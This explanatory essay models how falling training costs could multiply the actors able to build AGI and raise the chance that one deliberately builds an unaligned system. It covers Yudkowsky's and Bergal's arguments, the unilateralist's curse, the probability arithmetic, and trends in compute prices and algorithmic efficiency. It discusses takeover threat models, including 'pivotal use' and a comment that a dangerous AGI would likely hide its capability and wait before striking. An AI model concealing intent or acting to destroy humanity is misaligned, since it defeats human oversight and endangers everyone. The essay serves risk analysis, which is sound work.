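# Counting how many actors could build AGI as training costs fall

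## The argument and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Developers train modern AI systems by running a program over huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. The number of calculations this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The cost of training a system to a given level of performance tends to fall over time, because chips deliver more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations.

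An argument about catastrophic risk starts from that fall in price. It has four steps.

1. As a fixed capability gets cheaper to train, more companies, states, groups and individuals can afford it. Sooner or later this applies to AGI.
2. Each of those able to build AGI has some chance, possibly tiny, of building it unaligned on purpose.
3. Many small chances add up to a large one.
4. So, unless something intervenes, somebody does it.

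An actor is any company, state, group or person that decides for itself whether to build AGI. A capable actor also has the money, chips, knowledge and people to build it at a given date. Suppose there are N capable actors, each with a chance p of ever deliberately building unaligned AGI. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p stays the same as N grows, this chance approaches certainty, however small p is.

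An AGI is aligned if its goals lead it to serve humanity, or at least preserve it. If a laboratory tries to build an aligned AGI and gets a lethal system, that is an accident. In a deliberate unaligned build, somebody builds AGI without aiming for it to serve or preserve humanity. The builder might be a successionist, a person who holds that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good.

Most of the early writing is about accidents. In a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) sorted them into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the programmers misunderstand their own code, and the AI does something they did not expect. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so even success would help nobody. Both are failed attempts to build what he called Friendly AI, so neither covers someone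 who deliberately builds an unaligned AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AGI, worried more about accidents because "few people would deliberately choose to destroy the world". The four-step argument is compatible with that view, since it requires only that some such people exist and that the number of people in a position to act keep growing. It must also avoid what Yudkowsky called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, the inference that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. This ignores whether anyone would want to bake them. Yudkowsky was thinking of the motives of AIs, but an actor that can build unaligned AGI may likewise not choose to, and the argument's assumptions about motive are all contained in p.

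### A falling threshold

The best-known version of the first step is a joke. According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, Yudkowsky coined a "Moore's Law for Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name plays on Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast about the growing number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky's rate is not based on any measurement, and intelligence is a poor stand-in for money, materials and organisation. The joke does show how quickly the number of people who meet a threshold can grow as it falls. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so roughly one person in 740 scores above 145 and one in 44 above 130. At Yudkowsky's rate, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22 and a half years, and the number of people above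 it would grow about seventeenfold.

Yudkowsky had made the serious version of the point in the 2006 chapter. There he asked how much understanding a researcher needs to build AI with the hardware of the day, rather than the usual question of how much hardware AI requires. The better the computers, the less the researcher has to understand. His limiting case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all, through an enormous amount of trial and error. Moore's law therefore makes it steadily easier for people to build minds they do not understand. He saw no clear reason why greater computing power should also make *friendly* AI easier to build, since brute force does not solve that problem.

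He doubted that regulation could maintain the barrier permanently. Institutions might manage to control the few very expensive machines that count as supercomputers at a given time, but laptops eventually become as powerful. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas the raw material of AI is already in phones and dishwashers. The remaining protection is that people don't yet know how to use it to build dangerous AI.

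An early form of the third step appears toward the end of the chapter. Yudkowsky imagines a world in which a single AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs, and in which no AI is powerful enough to stop researchers from building one system after another. If they kept building, one of those systems would eventually destroy humanity. Safety would require every builder to cooperate indefinitely, which he thought unattainable. He was glad to find this combination of conditions unlikely, because he saw no way to survive it.

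In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world with AGI, five other actors will be able to as well. The prediction is the fourth item in *AGI Ruin*, his list of "lethalities", in the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He reasons that GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He does not derive either number, so the prediction is best read as his judgement. He adds that if every powerful actor refrained from building AGI, this would only postpone the deadline, because ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power would become able to build it. In his view, removing the deadline would require halting all progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

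In that list, being able to build AGI is practically the same as being able to destroy the world, because Yudkowsky expects that nobody will know how to align what they build, so even an actor with excellent intentions would kill everyone. The four-step argument borrows his picture of spreading capability and applies it to the narrower case of actors who do not want an aligned AGI. It would still hold if alignment were solved and the method published, because those actors would not use it.

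### A world of many builders

Asya Bergal wrote the post that comes closest to the argument's present shape. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, published by the research group AI Impacts, considers scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build the safe kind. She lists conditions that would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
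- Software holds progress back more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, so nobody can build up much of a lead. Their security may be poor, or others may be willing to go as far as extortion to get what researchers know.

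Much of the effect of the second and fourth conditions comes from their combination. If the missing ingredient is an idea and the machines to run it are already widespread, a single leak could enable many more actors to build AGI at once. If computing power is the bottleneck, a leak adds only the few actors who can pay for enough of it.

Bergal extrapolated from machine learning as it stood in 2020. She observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, while smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. The field also had strong norms of openness, and a laboratory that abandoned them risked losing recruits. She presented the argument tentatively and was unsure whether her scenario differed from those others had already discussed, though she thought most attention had gone to races among a small number of actors.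 She was more confident about the stakes, and thought AGI was much more likely to end in existential disaster if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could make it.

She uses "unsafe" to cover accidents as well as intent, and in her main scenario the dangerous systems arrive first. She also mentions, in a single sentence, a second scenario in which somebody builds safe AGI first but it lacks the defensive advantage to protect against unsafe AGI that others create soon afterwards. The four-step argument is largely about the second scenario.

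Commenters on Bergal's post had already discussed N and p. One thought a world with many capable actors was improbable, because a world with two or three would come first, and one of those would probably build AGI. The commenter allowed for exceptions if a large stock of computing hardware already existed when the method for building AGI became known, or if a ban on AGI research held for some years while the technology became cheaper. Another found it plausible that the average capable actor has only about a 1% chance of building unaligned AGI, in which case N could reach about a hundred before anyone did. Neither had data, and they disagreed mainly about how cautious people would be.

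Later writers have extended the first step to smaller actors. The forum post *The Dangers of AGI* describes a slow scenario in which an agreement between two nations gets harder to keep as other states, and then individuals, acquire the technology. It guesses that five more years of "Moore's Law" could be enough for a laptop to run a model of the class of Mythos, a 2026 system from Anthropic. However, the four-step argument counts the actors who can build AGI, and training a model takes far more computing than running one. The post allows ten to twenty years for training to come within reach of anyone with a small store of GPUs.

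### The unilateralist's curse

Theory outside the AI literature uses nearly the same mathematics. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. In one of their hypothetical cases, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and cools the planet. In a historical case, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have imported wild rabbits, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did, expecting a few of them to do little harm.

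In the model, every agent means well. Let V* be the true value of the initiative to the common good, and suppose that it is negative. No agent knows V*. Each sees V* plus its own random error, and acts if the result is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given agent wrongly sees a benefit is p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N agents does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of misjudging, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about one half. The group's average estimate may be excellent, but it doesn't affect the outcome, because the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent sees a benefit.

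Auctions have the same structure. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and so may well have paid too much, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent in such a situation holds back enough to cancel the group's bias toward action. They describe three ways to follow it. Agents can pool their information and deliberate. They can also lower their own estimates by reasoning that, if their choice decides the outcome, everyone else must have made a lower estimate. In the paper's worked example, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent in a group of two should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and an agent in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1. Finally, agents can keep their own opinion but defer to something like a law or a majority vote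 when they act. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

Critics reply that mavericks have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. The two sides disagree about initiatives whose value is uncertain.

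An actor that deliberately builds unaligned AGI, however, has made no mistake by its own values, so the group has no error to correct. Bostrom and colleagues confine their principle to agents "acting out of concern for the common good", which leaves out anyone indifferent to humanity. A successionist might claim to be acting for the common good, rightly understood. But the case for deferring to other people's estimates depends on everyone estimating the same quantity, and the successionist thinks everyone else is measuring the wrong thing.

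Under the curse, p shrinks as the initiative gets worse, because an agent must make a larger error to think it good. At a true value of −3, an agent's chance of misjudging it falls from 16% to about 0.1%. Clear evidence of danger therefore protects against agents who would misjudge the initiative, but much less against those who understand the danger and accept it.

Bostrom and colleagues briefly discuss an agent who will not defer. In a variant of the aerosol case, five nations can act, and four promise to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to proceed whatever the result. They ask whether the four should let it vote. Excluding it may be fair, and may give other nations a reason to keep their promises, but it would not stop the fifth nation from releasing its aerosols.

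### The conclusion drawn from it

The argument is mostly used to show that if persuasion cannot reach every builder, someone has to prevent the last few from building. On this view, the first aligned AGI must not only behave well but also help to stop later, unsafe ones. Yudkowsky already implied this in the card-drawing passage, writing that AIs designed to stay below some level of ability are no use unless they are strong enough to defeat AIs without that limit.

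Yudkowsky spells out the claim in the items after the two-year estimate in the 2022 list. While only one or a few actors have AGI, they must carry out what MIRI calls a "pivotal use", a single very large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all the GPUs, which he does not advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power such a task would take. He also maintains that no system weak enough to be harmless could do the job, so the aligned AGI has to be dangerous in its own right and still stay aligned. He compares an AI that is merely safe to a sponge, which nobody need fear but which would not stop Facebook AI Research, his recurring example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. Other writers dispute how much later builders would matter by then.

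## The chance that at least one actor builds

If N actors each have a chance p of building unaligned AGI and decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each actor has a chance 1 − p of never building it. Because the decisions are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that nobody builds it is (1 − p) × (1 − p) for two actors and (1 − p)^N for N actors. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

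Adding the individual chances gives pN, which overstates the chance that at least one actor builds. For two actors at 1% each, the sum is 2%, but the true chance is 1.99%, because the sum counts twice the case in which both build. The error grows with the number of actors, and for 200 actors at 1% each, the sum is 200% while the true chance is 87%. The product pN is instead the expected number of builders.

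When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. At p = 0.1% it is −0.0010005, and even at p = 10% it is only −0.105. So (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), where e is about 2.718, and the chance that at least one actor builds is about 1 − e^(−pN). For small p, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. For example, it is about the same for a thousand actors at 0.1% each as for a hundred at 1% each.

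One of the formula's two assumptions is that whether one actor builds is independent of whether any other does. This assumption fails if all the actors fear the same law or copy one another, and the true probability can then be far from the calculated one.

The other assumption, that every actor has the same p, is much easier to drop. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, dropped it for people able to end civilisation in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He shows that when the individual chances are small, only their sum matters, so someone with three times the usual chance counts as three ordinary people. This approximation works as long as nobody's chance is above about 10%. For example, if 990 careful actors each have a 0.01% chance and ten reckless ones each have a 5% chance, each reckless actor counts as 500 careful ones, and the group is equivalent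 to 5,990 careful actors. It has about a 45% chance of producing a builder, and the ten reckless actors account for more than four-fifths of the sum.

Above 10%, the shortcut understates the danger. If one actor is certain to build AGI and 99 never would, the average p is still 1%, but the chance that at least one builds is 100%. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives the example of someone who acquires a technology specifically to end civilisation.

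### How many actors it takes

The table gives the chance that at least one actor builds, for three values of p.

| Chance per actor (p) | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The chance that at least one actor builds AGI grows almost in proportion to N while it is small, then flattens out as it nears 100%. Cutting the number of actors by a given proportion therefore helps much less when the chance is already close to 100%. At p = 1%, going from 100 actors to 10 lowers the chance from 63% to under 10%, but going from 10,000 to 1,000 leaves it above 99.99%. Sotos uses the same ceiling to argue that superintelligence deserves less attention than engineered plagues. If people who can make such plagues already have a 99% chance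 of ending civilisation within twenty years, a murderous superintelligence can add at most one percentage point over that period.

To find the N that produces a given total T, set 1 − e^(−pN) equal to T and solve, which gives N ≈ −ln(1 − T)/p. Three values are worth remembering:

- A 50% chance takes about 0.69/p actors.
- A 95% chance takes about 3/p.
- A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

If each capable actor independently has a 1% chance of building AGI, the chance that at least one builds it reaches 50% with about 69 actors, 95% with 300 and 99% with 460. If each has a 0.01% chance, the numbers are about 6,900, 30,000 and 46,000. In both cases, going from 50% to 99% takes less than a sevenfold increase in the number of capable actors, which would happen in under three years if that number doubled every year.

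In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines a planet of 10 billion people, only 500 of whom have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the average is five presses per decade, and the chance of at least one is 99%. Torres uses the example to argue that error could become a greater threat than terrorism if such technologies spread. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate acts, with a different probability.

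The chance that at least one actor builds approaches certainty only if p does not shrink too fast as actors join. Suppose the first actor has a 1% chance of building and each newcomer is half as likely to build as the one before. The individual chances then add up to less than 2%, so the chance that at least one actor builds stays below 2% even with a million actors. For it to approach certainty, actors whose chances do not shrink this way must keep joining, but they need not be most of the newcomers.

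Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument, without the formula, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Once some actors can create advanced AI that plans and understands its situation, he expects more and more to become able to, unless someone works to prevent it. Their beliefs, values and incentives will vary, and even if many are careful enough, some plausibly won't be. But he adds that the same kind of abstract argument applies to many industries, and that what goes wrong in practice is an empirical question. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety. This is a fair caution, since the formula can't supply a value for p. The comparison is weaker on the effect of N, because the drug industry can survive one reckless company and tighten its rules afterwards, while in the argument about AGI a single builder may be enough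 to cause a catastrophe.

### Shah's one in a hundred

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the 1% estimate in the discussion of Bergal's 2020 post and drew from it the figure of about 100 actors. He was replying to the commenter who expected one of the first few capable actors to build AGI. Shah suggested that p might be so low because laws and regulations could hold actors back. The world might also come to share enough knowledge of the danger, perhaps through "warning shots" (smaller disasters that reveal it), safety research or natural human caution.

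If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of building AGI, the expected number of builders is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. In 37% of cases nobody builds, in another 37% exactly one actor does, and in the remaining 26% two or more do. The cases with several builders bring the average up to one.

Shah's figure of 100 is also the average position of the first builder, if actors become capable one at a time and each makes its choice before the next arrives. The chance that someone has built reaches 50% earlier, at the sixty-ninth actor, and there is a 90% chance that the first builder comes somewhere between about the fifth actor and the three-hundredth. So even someone who knew that p was 1% could not say with any confidence how many actors would become capable before one built AGI.

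The other commenter thought Shah was too optimistic and that argument and awareness-raising alone would not make actors that cautious. A severe warning shot might, but an AGI clever enough to do serious damage would probably also be clever enough to wait. Another participant doubted the 1% after talking to two people who wanted to build AGI, though that is a very small sample. The disagreement makes a large difference to N, since at p = 10% the chance that at least one actor builds passes 50% at the seventh actor.

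Shah's p is broader than the one in the four-step argument because it includes people who build unaligned AGI by mistake. Much of his reasoning is about these people, since common knowledge of the danger would do little to stop a successionist. If Shah's 1% is right for all unaligned builds, the chance of a deliberate one is at most 1%, and may be much lower. If one in ten of those builds were deliberate, p would be 0.1%, and it would take 693 actors instead of 69 to reach a 50% chance that at least one deliberately builds unaligned AGI.

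### How small p would have to be

The formula also shows how small p must be to keep the total risk below a limit ε. If p is below ε/N, the sum of the individual chances is below ε, and so is the chance that at least one actor builds. With 1,000 capable actors and a limit of 1%, each actor's p must stay below one in 100,000. If N grows tenfold, p must fall tenfold to keep the total risk the same.

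Keeping p below ε/N is enough whether or not the actors' choices are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. This limit may be stricter than necessary if the actors tend to make the same choice.

Sotos did a calculation of this kind for biotechnology. He imagined a future in which hospitals employ a million people who can engineer viruses, any of whom could end civilisation. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten years, each person's annual chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion. He called this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

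Even if p were that low, a clean track record could hardly establish it. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. If none of 1,000 capable actors had deliberately built unaligned AGI, that record would show that p was probably below 0.3%. But at p = 0.3%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 actors would build it. Showing that p was below one in 100,000 would take a clean record from about 300,000 actors. Confidence in a limit this strict has to come from knowing why actors would hold back or what would stop them.

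### What goes into p

Torres uses a thought experiment to argue that counting the people with access to a weapon is not enough to judge the risk. In world A, almost every citizen can get weapons able to destroy the world. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Peaceniks live in world A and psychopaths in world B, so A is safer even though more people have access. In terms of the formula, N is larger in A, but p is close to zero there.

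Wanting the outcome is only part of p. For a capable actor to deliberately build unaligned AGI, four things have to be true: it wants the outcome, it tries, its attempt is good enough to succeed, and nobody stops it. So p is the product of four chances:

p = P(wants) × P(tries, if it wants to) × P(succeeds, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it, if it would otherwise succeed)

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of capable actors want the outcome, a tenth of those try, half of the attempts are good enough to succeed, and outsiders fail to stop 40% of those. Each capable actor's chance of building is then p = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.001. It would take about 693 capable actors to reach a 50% chance that at least one builds, and about 3,000 to reach 95%.

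Leaving out a factor amounts to setting it to 1. The next table shows what this does to the example.

| What the estimate leaves out | Resulting p | Actors needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 693 |
| Whether the attempt succeeds | 0.2% | 347 |
| Whether anybody stops it | 0.25% | 277 |
| Whether the actor tries | 1% | 69 |
| Whether the actor wants the outcome | 2% | 35 |
| Everything except wanting the outcome | 5% | 14 |

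The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because surveys and public statements mostly reveal what people say they want. If 5% of capable actors would welcome unaligned AGI, using 5% as p in the formula would overstate p by a factor of 50. For 100 actors, the formula would then give 99%, when the right answer in this example is under 10%.

It is also possible to make p too small by counting the same obstacle twice. Each factor should be the share of actors who pass that step among those who passed the previous steps. In the example, 5% of capable actors want the outcome and 0.5% of all capable actors try, so the factor for trying is 10%. Multiplying 5% by 0.5% instead would count reluctance twice and make p twenty times too small. Splitting p into more steps makes this error more likely, because every extra factor below 1 lowers the result, whether or not it describes a separate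 obstacle.

The same obstacle must not reduce both N and p. Capable actors have the means to build AGI by definition, so the chance of success should cover only what can still go wrong, such as a failed training run. Sotos similarly counts only those who can both obtain a civilisation-ending weapon and deliver it. He therefore puts the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. He also treats defences as reducing the number of dangerous actors, whereas the four factors above include them in p. Either choice works if applied consistently.

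Finally, p has to be the share of capable actors who want the outcome, and they may differ from the general public. Bostrom and colleagues noticed this when they discussed who should vote on a risky initiative. Some agents can't carry it out only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means, so a vote among those who still can would lean towards going ahead. The same selection could make p higher among capable AGI builders than a public survey would suggest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that developers who spend less on alignment may increase their systems' capabilities faster. It also mentions that access to money and talent tends to be correlated with social responsibility, which could lower p.

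## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The number of actors that could build AGI depends on what it costs to build after somebody has built it once. Nobody can measure that yet, but for language models, researchers can compare the cost of first reaching a given level of performance with the cost of reaching it later. This cost of a fixed capability falls even while the cost of training the best models rises.

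### Two prices that move in opposite directions

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. If the trend held, the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The main reason is that frontier developers keep using more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) adopts an estimate of 4.5 times as much each year. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, as recent chip prices suggest, a run that uses 4.5 times as much compute the next year costs about three times as much.

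Spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, based on adding up figures from the research group Epoch AI. Some of those chips run finished models instead of training new ones.

Better methods have not made frontier models cheaper to train, because developers spend the savings on making the models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that gains in cost efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models" (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). A latecomer who is content with last year's performance can use the same gains to train a model for less money.

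The cost of using a trained model has also fallen for a fixed capability and risen for the most capable models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running models through standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

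In the four-step argument, the rising price determines who can build the first AGI and how much they pay. Later builders face the falling price, which reflects cheaper computing and better methods.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

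To get this figure, Epoch's researchers added up the computing performance of all the chips sold in each quarter, across 24 kinds of chip. They divided the total by what buyers had paid, adjusted for inflation, and fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025. Chips that sell well therefore count for more. A chip's performance is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise it.

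Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. A buyer who stayed with the H100, the previous generation's main chip, would have gained only about 25% in performance per dollar over nearly three years. The overall trend could easily be off because it depends so much on this one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

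A comparison over a longer period supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did when it came out in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, which is again about 49% a year.

Epoch's figures are based on chips' peak performance, which real training runs never reach. How close they come depends on software, memory and networking. Epoch's prices also leave out the rest of the server. For Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, Epoch used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

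### Why rents rose while chips improved

Most newcomers would rent their chips, and rental prices have gone up. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gets these figures from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

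Rents seem to have kept rising since. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual deals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. The $2.74 comes from a different index than SemiAnalysis's figures, so they are only roughly comparable. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported another weekly rise for the H100.

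Manufacturers set the purchase price of a new chip, while rent depends on demand for the machines that already exist. SemiAnalysis describes a jump in demand in early 2026 from AI agents, coding tools, image and video generation, and open-weight models. At the same time, memory prices rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which kept supply down. The big AI laboratories also renewed their contracts for old H100s instead of releasing them to the market. Epoch's series captures little of this because it stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the chips.

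When chips are scarce, their owners gain at the expense of renters. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Rented out around the clock, it brings in about $14,900 a year at $1.70 an hour and $20,600 at $2.35. At the higher rate, the owner recovers the price of the chip in 15 months instead of 21, not counting the cost of power, buildings and the rest of the server.

This usually works against a newcomer. SemiAnalysis finds that smaller laboratories mostly sign contracts of one to three years, although some have begun to accept longer terms and large advance payments to secure supply. The biggest laboratories sign for four or five years and take tens of thousands of chips at a time. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

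The final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to Josephson. Renting the chips to repeat it exactly would have cost about $52 million at the October 2025 rental price, $72 million at the March 2026 price and $85 million at the October 2026 price. The increase over the year is about 61%, enough to cancel about fourteen months of hardware progress at Epoch's rate. Renters can avoid part of the increase by moving to newer chips that do more work per hour, if any are available.

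High rents also give operators a reason to build more data centres, so rents should not stay far above the cost of new machines indefinitely. The rental price is the relevant one for a newcomer planning to train in the next year or two, but the trend in purchase prices is probably a better guide over five years.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The rest of the fall in cost comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the new method is f times as efficient. Better training data counts as part of the method.

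One way to measure the trend is to pick a test score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before it, and fit a line through those models. The slope shows how quickly the compute requirement is falling. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Its weakness is that few models have both a reliable compute estimate and comparable scores, so each line may pass through only a handful of points. Ho's extreme example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold improvement every month, or 244-million-fold in a year.

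The other common approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while b rises by 0.297, the logarithm of compute has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Compute itself then falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about 6.

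That result is very sensitive to k. The value of k from the Llama 2 family gives 4× a year, and the one from Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. Allowing for the statistical error in each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×.

Researchers can also train old and new designs side by side and measure the difference. This avoids guessing at other companies' training runs, but few researchers can afford it at large scale, so most experiment on small models and extrapolate.

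Six estimates show how far apart the answers are:

- **3×.** A 2024 paper by Ho and other colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports it, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. People usually round this to 3× a year.
- **2.1×.** Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran side-by-side experiments and extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. They first arrived at 2.23× a year and have since revised it to about 2.1×.
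- **1.57×.** Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran similar experiments with the recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025, which they describe in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).
- **6×.** This is the central estimate of the Rosetta Stone paper.
- **16× to 60×.** Aaron Scher drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The median line gives 16×, and an average weighted by his own judgement gives about 60×. Taking other evidence into account, he expects about 20× over the following year.
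- **10×.** This is Ho's best guess in 2026 for all stages of training together. He says that it might change with what he had for breakfast.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, in Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× (first version 2.23×) | none given | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 |
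| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 231 models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Statistical model, 179 models |
| Ho at Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement from all the evidence |
| Scher at MIRI | 16–60×, overall guess 20× | 2–200× | Lines through models, 2023–2025 |

The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and Han's range covers only the noise in their own experiments, while the ranges for Ho's 2026 guess and Scher's estimate are 80% intervals that cover everything Ho and Scher are unsure of.

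### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, the largest compute budget they tried, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the same change in model recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. A study that holds the data constant would miss most of the improvement at this scale.

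Patel and Han warn that carefully filtering data may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from messier text. They add that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that measures of efficiency don't reflect.

The two gains also do not multiply. Their product is 44×, but 1.57× a year for six years is only about 15×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same with changes to model design, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7× but the combination delivered 7.9×. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore tend to overestimate the total gain.

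**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can make a small model look very efficient. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes models known to be distilled, and its estimate is lower than Scher's, though the two also differ in other ways.

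A count of the actors that could build AGI should account for distillation when a stronger model is available to learn from, because latecomers do not have to pay to train that model. But distillation cannot make the first AGI cheaper, because there is no earlier AGI to learn from.

**Training to the test** pushes the estimates up. Developers know which tests people watch, and they can raise a model's scores on those tests without improving it as much at other work. A later model that matches an old score with less compute may therefore be worse than the old model at tasks the test leaves out. Ho thinks this is a reason to lower the estimates, but only slightly, because models carry over much of what they learn to new tasks.

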